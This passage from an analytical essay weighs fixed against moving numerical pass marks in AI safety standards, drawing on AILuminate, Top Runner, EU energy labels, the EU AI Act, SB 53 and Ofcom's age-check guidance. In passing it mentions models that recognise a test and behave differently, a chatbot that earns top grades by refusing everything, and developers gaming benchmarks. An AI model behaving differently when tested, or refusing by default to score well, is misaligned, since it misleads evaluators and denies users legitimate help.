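Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make the threshold stricter without a committee having to agree on a new number. The ratio is also fairly robust to a change of prompts. If new prompts doubled every system's violations, all the ratios would stay the same.

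The ratio compensates less well for mistakes by the automatic judge, which push grades towards the middle. Ghosh and colleagues say that the judge flags many acceptable answers, but that this affects grades much less because the reference suffers from the same bias. They are only partly right, because the bias does not fully cancel out. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers and misses no violations. A system with 1% violations would appear to have 2.98%, and a reference with 2% would appear to have 3.96%. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the system's grade would drop from "Very Good" to "Good". For a system with 6% violations, the same mistakes would lower the ratio from 3 to about 2 and raise the grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

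The scale will also need revision if the reference's violation rate becomes very low. If the reference had 0.05% violations, a system with 0.1% would have a ratio of 2, which means "Fair", but it would also meet the limit for "Excellent".

A relative pass mark can fall as well as rise. If the best small models left the comparison, perhaps because their successors had more than 15 billion parameters, a weaker model would become the reference and all grades would improve. A standard could prevent this by never lowering the required level, but it would then have to allow for changes in the test's difficulty.

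The threshold also stays the same unless somebody tests new models. The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Four were graded "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Developers can also avoid an unwelcome grade by prohibiting benchmarking or asking to be left out. MLCommons lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that are missing from its French results because their providers did one or the other.

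MLCommons protects the hidden prompts by keeping others in reserve, and developers never learn which prompts their system failed. Unlike China's standard, AILuminate has no limit on refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything could earn the top grade. MLCommons acknowledges this possibility but considers such systems outliers.

The loss of legal certainty is tolerable for a voluntary label. But a law that used the scale would have to freeze the reference for a stated period, because otherwise a developer could not know what score it needed until MLCommons had tested other companies' models.

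### The best product as the next minimum

Japan's Top Runner programme gives manufacturers more warning. Since 1999 it has based energy efficiency standards on the most efficient product on the market in each category. Every manufacturer must reach about that level by a target year, usually three to ten years later. The standard applies to the average efficiency of the units a manufacturer sells, so it can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones.

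The target is demanding, but a real product has already met it, and companies know it years in advance. According to Japan's economy ministry, the measured electricity use of refrigerators fell by about 55% between 1998 and 2004, when it had expected a fall of about 30%. Part of that fall may have appeared only in laboratory tests. In 2006 Japan changed its test because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than their labels stated.

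Two features of the programme would cause trouble in an AI standard. Averaging would let a company offset a chatbot that gives dangerous advice with a safer one, which would not help the people who used the first. Basing the next minimum on the best score would also be a problem, because the best score is partly luck. If 20 chatbots all had a true rate of 95% and each answered 1,000 random questions, the best would score about 96.3% on average, and the next minimum would be higher than any of them could reliably reach. AILuminate reduces this problem by using the second-best small model.

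Finally, the best product may score well because of something that others cannot copy. Japan left hybrids out when it chose the best cars on which to base its 2015 fuel economy standard, because they used a special technology and had a small share of the market. A committee setting an AI standard would similarly have to decide whether to leave out a very safe chatbot that cost ten times as much to run as others.

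### Rescaling when the top class fills up

The EU's energy label kept its original class thresholds as appliances improved. It began in the 1990s with classes from A to G. The EU later added A+, A++ and A+++, and from July 2012 it barred manufacturers from introducing most refrigerators below A+. The original seven classes then described refrigerators that had largely disappeared from the market.

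A 2017 regulation restored the A to G scale and set conditions for changing it again. The European Commission must review a label if it expects further technical progress and estimates that either 30% of the units sold are in class A or 50% are in classes A and B. Class A should be empty when a new scale starts, and the Commission should design the scale so that most models take at least ten years to reach that class.

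No committee could promise that an AI test would last ten years, since FrontierMath's hardest tier became saturated within 14 months. A review trigger would transfer better to AI than a fixed term. A standard could, for example, require a review once 80% of systems passed at the first attempt. Reviewers would then have to find out whether the systems had improved or developers had learned to prepare them for the test.

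Rescaling creates little legal uncertainty because the label only informs buyers. A refrigerator can drop several classes at once and remain on sale, since separate rules set the minimum efficiency. An AI standard could copy this division, with a scale that is revised often and a legal minimum that changes rarely and with long notice.

### Powers to amend and duties to review

The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or hardware efficiency. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is far quicker than revising a harmonised standard.

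The article leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Lowering it may make sense because better algorithms let developers build powerful models with less compute, but cheaper hardware also brings ordinary models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. A company planning a training run just below the threshold therefore cannot be sure that its model will stay outside the rules.

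California's SB 53 gives developers more certainty but is slower to adapt. The state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions, including its compute threshold, still fit the technology. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Neither threshold had changed by December 2026, although most of Anthropic's models that year had stayed below the Californian one. Officials may not use their power to amend a threshold, because they would have to defend the new number against the companies it affects, whereas leaving it alone requires no decision.

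### Expiry dates

A threshold with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework. A framework's benchmarks would become invalid unless evaluators periodically showed that the benchmarks still worked. Between reviews, an oversight body would watch for warning signs such as sudden saturation, top scores bunching together, leaked questions, and benchmark gains without matching real-world improvement.

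MLCommons requires companies that publish results from a retired version of AILuminate to call those results "obsolete" and say that nobody should base safety decisions on them.

An expiry date causes problems if the replacement is late. Suppose a pass mark expires after three years, and the committee starts on its successor the day the first one is published. At the average European pace of 4.3 years for drafting and listing, the new mark would arrive 1.3 years late. In the meantime, either no system could obtain a certificate, which would close the market to newcomers, or the old mark would stay in force and the expiry date would have no effect. The standard could name a fallback in advance, such as testing by an outside body that chooses its own questions, but this would be more expensive and its results harder to predict.

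Revalidation is also only as reliable as the evidence it uses. Gasser and colleagues cite the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror passed its prelaunch checks because the testing equipment was out of adjustment and nobody had made an effective independent check. A committee that reviews its test using only scores on that test could make the same mistake.

### The argument for leaving numbers out

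If moving numbers bring so much trouble, a committee might prefer to set none. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Once a rule contains a number, developers aim at it.
2. A number that developers aim at soon stops saying much about quality.
3. Committees revise standards too slowly to repair the damage.
4. Process requirements suffer less from these problems.

The coaching agencies in China and the hospital targets in England suggest that developers aim at a number when a lot depends on it. But a threshold can be too easy to attract much effort. By 2020 the best face-recognition systems did so much better than NIST's old false-match limit that their vendors had no reason to work towards it. Some rules, such as Top Runner, are meant to make companies aim at a number.

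Some targeted numbers stop being informative much sooner than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. A buyer can learn little from differences that small. But the report also describes continued improvement, so the bunching doesn't prove that the scores have become false. The ImageNet and Kaggle tests also held up well under heavy use.

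Gasser and colleagues call the decay of metrics inevitable. One of their reasons, that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, is misleading as a general description. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, but its parameters normally stay fixed while it answers. Lasting adaptation happens when developers train the next version, and withholding questions and detailed results from developers can slow it.

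Critics are right that European harmonised standards are slow to revise. In a presentation of their study, Akhtar and colleagues say that regulation needs stable measuring tools, but benchmarks gradually lose their ability to distinguish between models. Some revisions are faster. China turned its technical document into a national standard in 14 months, and changes made under the AI Act's power to amend need only a few months of scrutiny once the Commission has adopted them. Slow revision is therefore a stronger reason to move the number out of the main standard, for example into a short document that a regulator can update, than to have no number.

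Removing the numerical threshold helps only if process requirements suffer less from the same problems, and that is the argument's hardest premise to test.

### Ofcom's decision on age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Some age checks use AI to estimate age from a face. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* reports that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, decided against setting numerical thresholds, such as 99% accuracy, "at this stage".

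In January 2025 Ofcom instead set out four criteria: accuracy in laboratory tests, robustness in real conditions, reliability and fairness. It wanted guidance flexible enough for very different services and fast-changing technology. It noted that a method may do better on one criterion and worse on another, and left services to decide which trade-offs were acceptable. The duty on services to periodically review whether new technology could make their checks more accurate does not go out of date as a number would.

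For a similar reason, Ofcom declined to fix a "challenge age", the estimated age below which a user must provide further proof. Some respondents wanted 25, the age British shops often use for alcohol. If a system's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a challenge age of 25 would let through about 0.4% of 17-year-olds when the standard deviation is 3 years, and 5.5% when it is 5 years. A system with a standard deviation of 2 years could achieve 0.4% with a challenge age of just over 22, and would ask fewer young adults for further proof. Ofcom therefore advises a higher challenge age for less accurate systems.

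This is a good argument against one fixed age but a weaker one against a limit on errors, because a service that follows the advice must still decide how many 17-year-olds it may let through. Ofcom also found that a duty to test was not enough. It changed its draft guidance to make clear that the test results must show the method works, though it did not say how well.

The lack of a numerical threshold for "highly effective" age checks has caused uncertainty. In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to Ofcom asking it to assess what the term would mean for checking whether somebody is 16, ahead of a planned social media ban for younger children. Biometric Update criticised the letter for mentioning no benchmarks itself, in *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what ‘highly effective age assurance’*. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the company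 that runs Pornhub. According to Burt (2026), in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*, the question is whether checks on a user's device meet the standard. A published limit on errors would have narrowed such a dispute, though the two sides could still have argued about how to measure them.

Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed in October. According to *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s social* (Jackson, 2026), the assessment names four methods as capable of being highly effective: matching a photo to an identity document, digital identity services, checks through a bank, and facial age estimation. A company can learn from such a list which methods to consider, but not how many children may get past them.

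The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, says the industry will have to define the term through its own standards and certificates if Ofcom does not set a numerical pass mark, according to Biometric Update. It proposes that checks should stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s from reaching the most harmful content. Its members would benefit from a pass mark that their products can meet. The proposal also sets no limit on how many adults a check may turn away, so a check that rejected every user would meet it.

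When a standard omits the pass mark, somebody else usually has to choose it, often with less public discussion. Under the EU AI Act, companies are to choose their own accuracy levels, and Chinese provincial regulators reportedly apply unpublished pass marks.

An advantage of Ofcom's approach over a laboratory pass mark is that it addresses circumvention. Children may get round even an accurate check, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Ofcom requires services to take practical steps against this, and it will report on the problem within a year of the ban taking effect.

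### Whether procedures are harder to game

Gasser and colleagues argue for procedures. They imagine a platform whose AI maximises "user engagement" and learns to promote divisive content because it keeps people scrolling. An engagement target would reward this. They would instead have engineers, outside researchers and affected users meet regularly to ask who is being harmed, what would count as evidence of failure, and who has the right to raise the issue. Such a group could notice a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

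A company can also satisfy this requirement only on paper, by inviting friendly researchers, holding a short meeting before each release and filing the minutes. An auditor who reads the minutes is using them as a proxy for careful thought, much as a test score is a proxy for safety. Consultants can sell template documents as easily as they sell exam preparation. A company that chooses its own tests can also follow its procedure and still choose easy ones.

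Gaming a procedure is also harder to detect than gaming a numerical limit. If a rule allowed a benefits agency to accuse no more than 1% of honest claimants and the true figure was 4%, a journalist or a court with the records could show that the agency had broken it. If the rule only required the agency to "review errors appropriately", the agency could reply that it had held the reviews. MLCommons (2026) similarly criticises ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for setting requirements for procedures without specifying the measurements that would show that a model's risks are acceptable. The criticism is fair, though MLCommons has an interest in making it because it is building a testing programme to fill that gap.

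A product can also pass a numerical test while failing to meet the test's purpose. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests for years, and each pass gave inspectors a reason not to investigate. A group with the power to ask why the air near roads was not getting cleaner might have found the problem sooner. To learn whether numerical thresholds or procedures lose their effectiveness faster, researchers would have to compare similar companies under each and measure the harm independently. Without such evidence, the premise that procedures hold their effectiveness longer is plausible for harms that nobody knows how to measure and doubtful for errors that are easy to count.

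### Several metrics at once

Gasser and colleagues would keep measurement, but they recommend using several metrics that constrain one another. For a hiring system, one metric would measure whether it identifies suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether its performance holds up across different sets of applicants. They oppose combining the results into one score because a gain on one metric can then hide a loss on another.

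AILuminate's separate grades for each hazard show why this matters. Suppose that the reference has 2% violations on every hazard, and a chatbot has 1% on 11 of the 12 hazards and 13% on self-harm. Its average is

(11 × 1% + 13%) ÷ 12 = 2%

It is rated "Good" overall, but its self-harm ratio of 6.5 is "Poor". It would fail a standard that required at least "Good" on every hazard.

Using several metrics also makes gaming harder if a trick that improves one worsens another, as with China's limits on both harmful answers and refusals. Metrics that move together don't give this protection, so adding ten similar safety tests would do little to prevent gaming.

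Adding tests also makes a good system more likely to fail one by chance. If it has a 98% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.98¹² ≈ 78%. The committee would have to use more questions, allow a retest or set each mark slightly lower. It would also have to decide what to do when the goals conflict. A hiring system may be unable to achieve both the highest accuracy and equal selection rates, and the committee can't use a statistical method to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

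A developer can still train for a whole set of published tests, so at least one measure should come from actual use, such as the share of an agency's decisions overturned on appeal. Developers cannot train for such a measure in the same way, although an agency could still improve its figure by making appeals harder.
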